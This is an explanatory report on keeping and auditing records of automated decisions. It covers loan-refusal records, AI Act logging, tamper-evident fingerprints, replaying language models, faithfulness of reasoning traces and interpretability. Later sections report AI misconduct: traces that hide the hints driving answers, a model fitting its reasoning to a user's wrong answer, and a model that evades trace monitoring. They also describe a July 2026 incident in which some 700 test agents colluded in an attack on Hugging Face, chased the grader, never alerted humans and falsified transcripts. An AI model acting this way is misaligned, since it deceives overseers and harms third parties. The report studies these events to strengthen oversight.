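A replay shows that the model gave this output, but not why. If engineers replay the neural network that estimated an applicant's risk at 55%, they get 55% again, and they have to change an input to find a cause. A replay also can't reveal that the missed payments belonged to someone else with the same name, because the model would repeat the mistake.

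### A complete record of the loan refusal

This is what the bank might store about the man who scored 70 points. The details are invented.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Credit-bureau file of 2 March 2026: four accounts in good standing, opened 1, 2, 4 and 5 years earlier; debts of €6,500 against limits of €10,000; one late payment, in June 2025 |
| Processing code | Version 3.2, which calculated an average account age of 3 years and debt at 65% of limits |
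| Model | Points table, version 7 |
| Threshold | 90 points |
| Random seed | None, because the calculation involves no chance |
| Output | 25 + 5 + 20 + 20 = 70 points, refuse; Monday 2 March, 14:05 |
| Explanation values | 17 points short on debt and 7 on late payments, compared with applicants who narrowly passed (comparison data of January 2026) |
| Rule applied | Lending policy, section 4: refuse below 90 points unless the officer finds an error or new information |
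| Human action | Officer 41 opened the case on Tuesday 3 March at 10:02, checked the debts against the bureau file, found no error and confirmed the refusal at 10:13 |
| Notice | Letter of Wednesday 4 March giving debt and late payments as the reasons; copy attached |
| Limits | Applies to this application only and does not rule out a smaller loan |
| Challenge | The complaints office corrects wrong data and arranges a new review |

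The bank keeps the debts and credit limits as well as the 65% because the percentage depends on the processing code. If a later version also counted an unused overdraft of €1,000 as credit, his debt would be 59% of his limits and his score 85. An engineer who replayed the case with the new code would get the wrong score and might conclude that someone had tampered with the record.

The entry for the officer includes what she checked. From her number and a time alone, a court could not tell whether she had reviewed the case or just clicked a button.

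The bank should write the record as it makes the decision. Courts distrust reasons given later, and Brandes points out that a reader can't tell an accurate record written afterwards from a rationalisation.

### What the rules on records require

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article lists required contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, which must log when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, as the online guide *Record-keeping* notes, the Act does not specify the data, so the provider has to work out what to log from the system's purpose and risks.

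Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, require otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging duty starts on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk requirements.

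Six months is short compared with how long disputes last. CK won her first ruling against Dun & Bradstreet Austria in 2019, and the Court of Justice decided her case in 2025. Regulation B requires American lenders to keep a consumer's application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying the applicant. A bank that deletes everything after six months could be unable to answer an ordinary request.

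Logs that satisfy Article 12 may also leave out what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs concentrate on events inside the system, such as inputs, outputs and model versions, while many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible or from oversight that nobody exercised. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a more basic problem, which is that medium-sized companies usually have a retention policy but often can't prove that it covers their AI systems.

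EASA's concept paper is more specific about aircraft and air traffic control. Its objective EXP-09 calls for a way to record, and later retrieve, the data needed to explain a system's behaviour and its interactions with the user. EASA expects a manufacturer to comply by recording enough to reconstruct the inputs and outputs in order. Objective EXP-08 adds the results of the system's own checks on whether its inputs were within the conditions it was designed for, whether its outputs were within the expected limits, and whether its confidence was high enough.

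EASA distinguishes three uses of the data. The airline monitors whether people are using the system safely, the manufacturer looks for gradual changes in the system's performance, and accident investigators reconstruct what went wrong. Investigators need the aircraft to have memory that survives a crash and holds data for long periods without power, and they need tools to make the data readable. To investigate a miscommunication between the pilot and the system, they may also need voice recordings or images of the pilot's workstation.

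All of this is still guidance. EASA (2026) consulted on a new version of the concept paper until August. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that by September the agency had not yet responded to comments on a separate, formal proposal for AI rules.

Cars have a much simpler device, the event data recorder, which saves readings such as speed and braking around a crash. American rules have specified five seconds of data before the impact, at two readings a second, and an amendment of December 2024 extends this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. An investigator can use this data to tell when the car braked, but not whether it braked because the software mistook a shadow for a pedestrian.

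### Whether the record is good enough

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Cobbe, Lee and Singh divide the process into commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them, and ask what the organisation should record at each stage to meet a reviewer's needs. They say the information should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use it. A reviewer needs records from every stage because the record of a single loan refusal can be faultless even if the bank made a mistake at another stage, for instance by training its model only on loans from boom years.

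Cobbe and colleagues leave the format of the records to later work. Brandes proposes a format for individual decisions. He calls a record sufficient if it is true and if someone with only the record and the documents it cites can explain the decision, judge how far to rely on it, work it out again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it. He derives ten questions that a record must answer. The loan record's entries on limits and challenge come from that list.

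Brandes also separates four properties that are easy to confuse:

| Property | What it means | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The fields are present, filled in and consistent | Software |
| Adequacy | The answers are specific enough to use | A reader |
| Fidelity | The record is true | Evidence from outside the record |
| Merits | The decision was right | A review of the decision itself |

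A sufficient record must be adequate and faithful, but the decision it records need not be sound, because a good record of a bad decision lets someone find the error. In one constructed example, a rule treats a change to a clinical trial as important if researchers made it after they began enrolling patients. The system applies the rule to a change made before the study started. A reader can spot this error by comparing the dates in the record with the rule.

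Software that checks only whether a record conforms to its format misses a lot. Brandes tested a format he had designed and found that a record could pass validation with all 19 fields meant to answer his questions left blank. He then added stricter checks, but a false record he wrote, which changed a split vote between reviewers to a unanimous one, passed them all. He designed the format, the checks and the test cases himself, so the results show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

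Brandes's 25 real statements of reasons from online platforms show that a required form can be filled in without explaining the decision. Eighteen had no text on why the item fell under the rule, and none of the 25 described a way to challenge the decision or indicated whether anyone could reconstruct it. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another admitted that it did not know a date and had copied one from elsewhere so that it could upload the form. Brandes saw only the public database entries, and platforms must tell users about appeals in the notices they send them, so the lack of appeal information in the entries is less serious than it looks.

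People can also falsify records. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was positive. But some described colleagues altering records, in one case changing them in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards.

### Showing that nobody altered the record

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues propose a defence against such changes, the cryptographic commitment. It works like a sealed envelope that the bank hands to an outsider on the day of the decision. The bank calculates

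$$c = H(m, r)$$

where $m$ is the record, $r$ a long random number that the bank keeps secret, and $H$ a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short "fingerprint" $c$. With a common function called SHA-256, the fingerprint is 32 bytes long. If someone changes one digit of the record, the fingerprint comes out completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to find another record that produces the same one.

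The bank gives the fingerprint $c$ to a regulator or another outside body. If the applicant sues, the bank gives the court the record $m$ and the random number $r$, and the court's expert recalculates the fingerprint. If the result matches $c$, the record has not changed since the bank deposited the fingerprint. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents. Without it, someone who knew everything in the record except the score could try every possible score until the fingerprint matched.

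The bank can also link its records in a chain by including the previous fingerprint in each new one:

$$c_i = H(m_i, r_i, c_{i-1})$$

If each record's fingerprint depends on the one before it, anyone who changes an old record has to recalculate every later fingerprint. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes a system that writes such a chain while it works through a case. A bank that holds the only copy could quietly recalculate the whole chain, so it should regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider.

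Kroll and colleagues point out that an organisation can also commit to its decision rule before using it. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it applied this rule in a particular case, without revealing the rule. The company behind COMPAS could in principle have proved to Loomis that it had scored him by the same secret method as everyone else, though not that the method was fair. Such proofs take far more computing than a fingerprint, which makes them difficult to use with large models.

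A commitment cannot show that a record was true when it was made. If the loan officer recorded an eleven-minute review that never took place, the fingerprint only proves that the false record hasn't been changed since. A commitment also can't show that the set of records is complete, because a decision that nobody recorded has no fingerprint. Brandes cites work by Zhao and colleagues showing that a record written only by the organisation under audit can't prove that nothing was left out. An auditor therefore needs records from someone else, such as the credit bureau's log of the bank's enquiries. If that log lists 10,000 applicants and the bank has records of 9,940 decisions, the auditor can ask about the other 60.

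### Replaying a language model

Engineers can usually replay a decision made by a points table or a small neural network if they have the inputs, the model and the code. Decisions by large language models are harder to replay. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next token. The software normally uses these probabilities to draw one at random. Users who want repeatable answers can have it always pick the most probable token instead, but the same question can still get different answers.

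Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explained the main cause in September 2025. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of the company's post, gives the example of a computer that adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros, then subtracts the large number and gets 0. If it subtracts the large number from itself before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

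A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the order of the additions depends on the batch size. According to the post, as quoted by Willison (2025), answers vary mainly because the load on the server varies. A bank may therefore get a slightly different calculation at noon than at midnight. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the software picks, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice. When the company asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with randomness off, it got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

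The company solved the problem by writing calculation routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and got 1,000 identical answers from a smaller model. The fixed order is often not the fastest one, however. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the cost. *LLM-42* (2026) and *CoRun* (2026) measured how much such routines slow down a server:

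| Source of the figure | What it measures | Effect of making answers repeatable |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Time to produce 1,000 answers | 26 seconds became 42, about 62% longer |
| SGLang | Overhead | About 34% |
| *LLM-42* | Peak speed of matrix multiplication | 63% lower |
| *LLM-42* | Output of a whole batch when one request must be repeatable | 56% lower |
| *CoRun* | Overhead for matrix multiplication, worst case | 36 times |

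These figures measure different things, so they can't be ranked. Going from 26 to 42 seconds is a 62% increase in time, which cuts the server's throughput by about 38%, though *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls the 62% a loss of throughput. The very large figure from *CoRun* applies to one type of calculation, not to a whole answer.

Newer methods try to avoid the slow routines. With *LLM-42*, the server generates text at normal speed, then checks it under fixed conditions and redoes any part that differs. Most of the extra computation goes to the requests that need it. *CoRun* keeps most of the fast routines and pads each batch to a standard size, so the order of addition stays the same. But fixing the arithmetic isn't always enough. *Vosti* (2026) explains that servers also split long prompts into pieces and reuse stored results from earlier requests, and these steps must not change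 what the model receives.

A bank that rents a language model from another company usually can't control any of this. It should store the exact prompt and answer, which is enough to establish the sequence of events. To find out whether one input mattered, it can run the prompt many times with the original input and many times with a changed one. If the model recommends refusal in 96 of 100 runs with the original payslip and in 41 of 100 with a corrected one, the payslip clearly made a difference, although no single run can prove it.

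The overhead of exact replay is easiest to justify when a decision is based only on the model's text, with no payslip or other document that an auditor could check instead.

### Storage, privacy and retention

The records cost little to store. At 10 kilobytes per record, a million decisions a day take up 10 gigabytes, or about 3.7 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Fingerprints would add 32 megabytes a day. The bank also has to keep each old model, and it needs people who can still run it. An old credit model may take up very little space, but a language model with 235 billion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, needs 470 gigabytes.

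Cars produce far more data. Suppose a car has eight cameras, each taking 30 pictures a second with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and three bytes per pixel. Uncompressed, the pictures come to about 1.5 gigabytes a second. The cameras would match the bank's 10 gigabytes in less than seven seconds and its yearly total in about 41 minutes.

A manufacturer can instead keep overwriting old images and save only the 30 seconds around a crash or sudden braking, which takes about 45 gigabytes. Compressing the video reduces this a great deal, but most video compression discards detail. An engineer who replays the compressed images is therefore not giving the software its original inputs, and it may no longer detect a pedestrian in the shadow. The manufacturer could also store only the software's conclusions, such as "pedestrian, 14 metres ahead", which are enough to establish the sequence of events but not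 to replay it.

Privacy law limits how much an organisation may keep and for how long. The GDPR sets no fixed period, but allows personal data to be held only as long as the purpose for holding it requires. A complete decision record is a detailed file on someone's finances or health, and it can leak. A bank should work out how long an applicant can still complain or sue, keep the record until then, and write down why it chose that period. If a dispute begins, it should suspend deletion of the record for that case.

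The bank may be tempted to delete the record sooner, for the same reason that German authorities might prefer speed cameras that store no raw data. But a missing record can also hurt the bank, which then can't show that it treated the applicant properly.

The bank can encrypt each record with its own key and destroy the key when the period ends. If it deletes the record and the random number but keeps the fingerprint, the chain stays intact and the contents are unreadable. Regulators may still regard the remaining fingerprint as personal data, so the bank should ask them before relying on this.

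### When someone else holds the evidence

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for his phone, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

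According to the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the car sent a package of data to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla maintained for years that it didn't have the package. The plaintiffs' experts recovered data from the car's computer, and Tesla eventually found the package on its own servers. Tesla called its handling of the data clumsy but denied hiding anything.

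In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the result could still change.

The record in this case existed, but the plaintiffs depended on their opponent to find it. In its guidance, EASA expects tools for retrieving the data, but such tools don't prevent one party from controlling the only copy. If the car had sent a fingerprint of the package to an outside body, the plaintiffs would have known from the start that the package existed, and could have checked later that they had received the original. A second copy with a neutral party would have protected them better, because a fingerprint can't be used to recover lost data.

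The same problem arises without any crash when several companies contribute to a decision. A bank may buy a score from an agency, which runs its software on a cloud provider's servers and uses a language model from a fourth company. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observe that the organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. Companies that connect to an outside AI service often log what they send and receive, but not the model version, the instructions and documents the model was given, or the thresholds applied to its answer. The supplier may also update the model without the customer noticing.

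The AI Act doesn't fully solve this, because Articles 19 and 26(6) cover only logs under the organisation's own control. The bank has to fill the gap in its contracts, which can require each supplier to return a version number with every output, use the bank's case number in its own logs, keep those logs as long as the bank keeps its record, and make them available in a dispute. A supplier with many small customers may refuse. The bank can still store what it sent and received, but it may be unable to find out which procedure the agency "actually applied" to the applicant's data, which *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* entitles him to ask.

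## Explaining the decisions of reasoning models and agents

Some language models that a bank can rent write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, looks like a real-time explanation at no extra cost. The loan officer could read it before the refusal goes out, and the bank could add it to the decision record. Both uses require the trace to describe what produced the answer.

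### How a reasoning trace arises

Everything a language model has written so far becomes input for the next token. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then it only has to add 340 and 68. The trace works like scratch paper, so models solve many hard problems better when they write one. Developers reinforce this by letting a model attempt many problems and adjusting it to make the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely.

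Such training rewards correct answers, whether or not the trace accurately describes how the model reached them. For each token, the network performs billions of calculations that never appear in the text. An applicant's surname could influence the decision through those calculations, even if the model then writes a sensible explanation about his debts. Desai and Riedl therefore treat traces as rationales. Users can find mistakes in them, but the traces are not guaranteed to match how the model reached its output.

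The risk that a reasoning trace leaves out everything that produced the answer is smaller for long calculations, because the model has to write down intermediate results to use them. But a model could decide whether to refuse a loan without writing anything down, because the decision is a single yes or no.

### Testing traces with hints

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how often traces leave out something important. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once unchanged and once with a hint at a particular answer. One kind of hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another placed the answer in data attached to the question. If the model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful trace should mention the hint. The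 researchers corrected for answers that would have changed by chance.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The rates were lower on harder questions. Unfaithful traces were on average longer than faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Further training on correct answers raised Claude's rate at first, but it then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

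*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) repeated the idea with 12 newer models whose weights anyone can download. It examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer, and checked both the trace and the final answer that a user would normally read:

| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace mentions the hint** | 32.3% | 55.4% |
| **Trace omits it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

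The traces mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases and the final answers in only about 33%. A bank that saves the answer and discards the trace would lose much of the evidence. Some suppliers give customers only a summary of the trace, which could have the same effect. The models and hints differed from those in Anthropic's experiment, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it, so the 88% doesn't prove that traces have become more faithful since then. Results also varied widely between models and kinds of hint.

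Hints are an easy test in one respect, because the researchers know what the trace should mention. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked at ordinary problems without hints and found traces that covered gaps in the argument with illogical shortcuts. In a separate session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a clearly illogical step in all 13 of its answers where people had confirmed such a shortcut, which suggests that it could have recognised the mistakes. But it also flagged 40 of the other 56 answers, which weakens this evidence.

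A trace can also fail to correct a bias that was there before the model wrote it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), models gave more weight to sources that described their methods in scientific language, but hardly any less to sources whose statistics were impossible. Turning reasoning on didn't help any of the four models compared. Their responses to impossible and valid figures stayed within 0.03 of each other on the study's scale. A loan officer who read a trace carefully discussing an accountant's report might assume that the model had checked the numbers.

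*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures a trace's legibility (whether a person can follow it) and its coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The leading models of the time scored high on both. Such traces are useful to someone checking an argument, but a trace can score perfectly and still be unfaithful. If the professor's remark made the model choose C, a complete argument for C justifies the answer without having caused it.

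Reading the trace therefore can't show whether an applicant's surname affected a refusal. To find out, the bank has to run repeated tests with a different surname, as it would with a corrected payslip. The Dutch data protection authority likewise doesn't accept a language model's own account of its decision as an explanation.

### The price of readable reasoning

In December 2025 OpenAI published work on evaluating "monitorability", meaning how well someone who reads a model's trace can predict a particular fact about its behaviour, such as whether it used a hint. The reader is usually a second model. OpenAI's score multiplies two rates:

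$$M = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of cases with the behaviour that the reader catches, and TNR is the share of cases without it that the reader clears. A reader who catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A reader who flags every case catches 100% but clears none, so scores zero.

Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and that its trace is then easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing in total, and OpenAI calls the difference a "monitorability tax". In this invented example, both models answer equally well:

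| | Tokens written | Computing per token | Total computing | Tokens per second | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 500 | 10 units | 5,000 units | 100 | 5 seconds |
| Small model | 4,000 | 2 units | 8,000 units | 200 | 20 seconds |

The bank would pay 60% more for computing and wait 15 seconds longer. The delay hardly matters for a loan refusal with two days to spare, but it rules out the small model for card payments. There are also tasks the small model can't do however long it reasons. On those tasks, getting a readable trace means giving up capability as well as using more computing.

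Someone also has to read the longer trace. A person reading four words a second needs about 12.5 minutes for 4,000 tokens, or 3,000 words, which is more than the loan officer's 2.4 minutes per case. Companies therefore use other models to monitor traces, which cost money to run too.

A different design makes reasoning cheaper by not writing it out at all. An ordinary model ends each step with a long list of numbers, a vector, which it reduces to a single token before continuing. In December 2024 Hao and colleagues presented a method called Coconut, which feeds the vector straight back into the model. They compared it with written reasoning on a small language model:

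| Task | Written reasoning | Reasoning in vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles that require planning (ProsQA) | 77.5% correct, 49 tokens | 97.0% correct, 14 tokens |
| Simpler logic puzzles (ProntoQA) | 98.8% correct, 93 tokens | 99.8% correct, 9 tokens |
| School maths problems (GSM8k) | 42.9% correct, 25 tokens | 34.1% correct, 8 tokens |

Reasoning in vectors was always shorter, but it was less accurate on the maths problems. In 2025 Geiping and colleagues built a larger model that sends its vectors through the same layers repeatedly. The model has 3.5 billion parameters, but it kept improving on reasoning tests as it used more computing, up to the amount a 50-billion-parameter model would normally use. Neither experiment shows what a leading commercial model would gain from such a design.

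*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that models that reason in vectors instead of text limit how much of the reasoning people can see, even if nobody intends that. It suggests studying hybrids that do some of their reasoning in vectors and some in text. A bank using a hybrid could read the written part of the reasoning, but it would have to test whether the decision depended on that part.

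The issue became practical in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model's documentation reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. It also reports lower scores than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter answers alone don't explain the decrease. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its trace.

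OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it pushed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. A better-behaved model may therefore be harder to check. Models can sometimes reason in ways their traces don't reveal, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the trace. It also monitors all of Astra's external tool use for misbehaviour, which it says takes significant computing power.

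Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped design, which repeats the model's layers as Geiping's model does. Safety experts told the magazine that they worried most about the precedent, since competitors might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. But the loops may not have caused Astra's lower scores. Sify notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the connection, and cites the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, who considers it much weaker than headlines suggested. It is therefore unclear how much performance, if any, OpenAI gained in exchange for the less readable traces.

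### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look for the cause of an answer in the network's own calculations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) applied a method called circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The researchers trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network, made of "features" that each respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. For a given answer, they mapped which features influenced which others, grouped the features by hand into a diagram, and tested the diagram by suppressing features in the original model.

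Researchers found that a model adding 36 and 59 used one path to estimate the approximate size of the sum and another to work out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had correctly got 95, it described a different method, carrying the one, as children learn at school.

In another case, a user asked for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and said they had got 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which would give the user's answer. The cosine is about 0.76, which gives 3. The trace looked like a calculation, and only the diagram showed that the model had derived the figure from the user's answer.

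Circuit tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the diagrams captured only part of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words. If the time grew only in proportion to length, at three hours per 50 words, a 2,000-word loan file would take about 120 hours. The method therefore suits research and perhaps a few important investigations, but it is too slow to explain a decision as the model makes it.

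Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, describes a much cheaper technique, the Jacobian lens. It looks for words that the model is in a position to say, whether or not it says them. For each layer $\ell$ of the network, the researchers measured how a small change in the vector $h_\ell$ at one point in the text alters the final-layer vector there and at later points, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts:

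$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are positions in the text. To examine a new case, software multiplies the case's vector by $J_\ell$ and uses the model's own vocabulary table to turn the result into a ranked list of words. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lists showed 21, then 42 and finally 49 in successively later layers, although the model wrote only 49.

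The researchers tested whether such words affect the answer by swapping them. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lists. After the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the network, it answered 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, a swap produced the answer that fitted the new word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These figures measure how often the method can redirect a simple chain of reasoning, not what share of everyday decisions it can explain.

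A word in the list may also have no effect on the output. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the network. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" had appeared in the lists for that task too. The lens could describe no more than 10% of the total variation in the network's activity.

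If "surname" appeared in the list, the bank would have a reason to investigate but no proof of discrimination, and its absence wouldn't prove fairness. The lens lists only concepts that fit into a single token and doesn't show how they relate. The researchers can't make sense of some lists. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* recommends the lens for flagging cases for review but does not claim that it is sufficient for monitoring.

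The lens could run during a decision, because it needs only one matrix multiplication per layer and the matrix is calculated only once per model. People couldn't read all the results, since a 2,000-token file would produce 50,000 lists across 25 layers. Software could search the lists for a few chosen words and, if it finds any, hold the refusal until a person has looked at it. But the bank would need access to the model's internal vectors, which customers who rent a model normally don't get.

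### Reconstructing the reasons of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much outsiders can learn from traces that a company has kept.

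| Record | What it helped establish | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts with full traces | The agents' actions and the grounds they wrote down | Exact times of individual actions, and small parts of most transcripts |
| Over 70,000 messages and files | Who had shared information or given assignments | Messages sent through other channels |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | How OpenAI had compiled the data | Independent confirmation |
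| The main model involved | Nothing, because OpenAI had deactivated it | Any chance to rerun a decision |

The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They could then follow the incident from the first messages on 8 July to the end of the attack, and trace many messages to the agents that wrote them.

To find out why the agents had joined in, they also had other AI agents classify the traces of 100 participants that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several motives. In 97 traces, these included learning about or gaining access to the program that would score the agents' tasks. In 89 they included finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and in 21 they included helping other agents. METR didn't have time to check the classifications closely.

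Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Their traces showed that they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by the wrong method. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents already had answers that would have passed. The agents' search for information about the scoring program would have looked pointless in a log of their actions alone, which would not have shown the mistaken assumption behind it.

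The traces also contained evidence about whether the agents had misunderstood their instructions. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and others were doing the same. METR found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. It searched all the transcripts and found three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none that did.

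It is harder to establish whether these written reasons caused the behaviour. The agents' messages are a partly independent check, because agents also told each other what they were looking for, and some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the group. The decisive experiment would run new agents on the same tasks and tell them truthfully that nobody would check their methods. If far fewer joined an attack, their expectation about the scoring program must have mattered. METR couldn't try this because about 95% of the agents ran on the deactivated model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers.

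The amount of text added to the uncertainty. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each had contained only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading four words a second would have needed almost 38 working years to read 1,300 of them. METR instead used agents to read the material, which took roughly $400,000 worth of computing. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart.

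The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and that one failed to make clear that an action was deceptive. METR could not rule out that they had misled the investigators on purpose. The human investigators also had trouble with the text. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

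The record wasn't fully reliable either. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more thorough changes. The investigators also began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, and substantially revised their report after receiving a broader set of nearly 1,200.

According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of future incidents to be able to run every model involved, reproduce its behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to the model after the attack, but a company can do that and still keep a working copy for authorised investigators to run in isolation. The company should also record the time of each action and store the transcripts where the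 agents can't alter them.

### When an agent should explain

No person could have followed the traces of 1,200 agents as they appeared. Someone who sends a single agent to book a trip can follow what it does, but explanations at every step may take more of her time than booking the trip herself. Suppose the agent takes 40 actions, three of which she can't undo, such as paying for a flight. She needs 30 seconds to read each explanation, and if the agent waits for her approval, she replies after ten minutes on average:

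| When the agent explains | Her reading time | Time the agent waits | What she can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 20 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | Everything |
| Before the three irreversible actions | 1.5 minutes | 30 minutes | Those three, and earlier actions she can undo |
| After every action | 20 minutes | None | Later actions, and earlier ones she can undo |
| Once at the end | 30 seconds | None | Only actions she can undo |

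Approving every action gives her the most control in theory, but she is likely to start clicking "approve" without reading. Desai and Riedl also note that constant confirmation defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. An explanation after every action avoids waiting for approval and still lets her catch a wrong date before the agent books a hotel to match it. This matters on long tasks because small risks add up. If each action independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 40 actions is about 55%.

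A report at the end is enough for tasks such as sorting files, if the agent keeps the originals. If the agent books a non-refundable flight the user doesn't want, a report afterwards comes too late to prevent the loss. Desai and Riedl describe a user who asks an agent to get an urgent document to an office by nine the next morning. The agent chooses a courier that costs $150 and promises delivery by ten. Afterwards, the agent could explain that it prioritized speed because the user had called the matter urgent and set no price limit. If it gave the same explanation before placing the order, the user could set a limit or point out that ten is too late.

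Explaining an action beforehand also reduces the problem of unfaithful traces. The user can judge a proposal to pay $150 for delivery by ten without knowing what went on inside the model, and she can later compare the proposal with what the agent did. But she needs to see the alternatives. In another of Desai and Riedl's examples, an agent with a budget of $450 buys a record player for $350 although another shop sells the same model for $300. The agent might favour the first shop because the agent's developer earns a commission. A message reading only "within your budget" would be true but hide the conflict of interest.

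For most long tasks, the agent should pause before irreversible actions and show the main alternatives, log every action without asking anyone to read the log, and send a short report at the end. It should also message the user during the task if something unexpected happens, such as a price rising above her limit.

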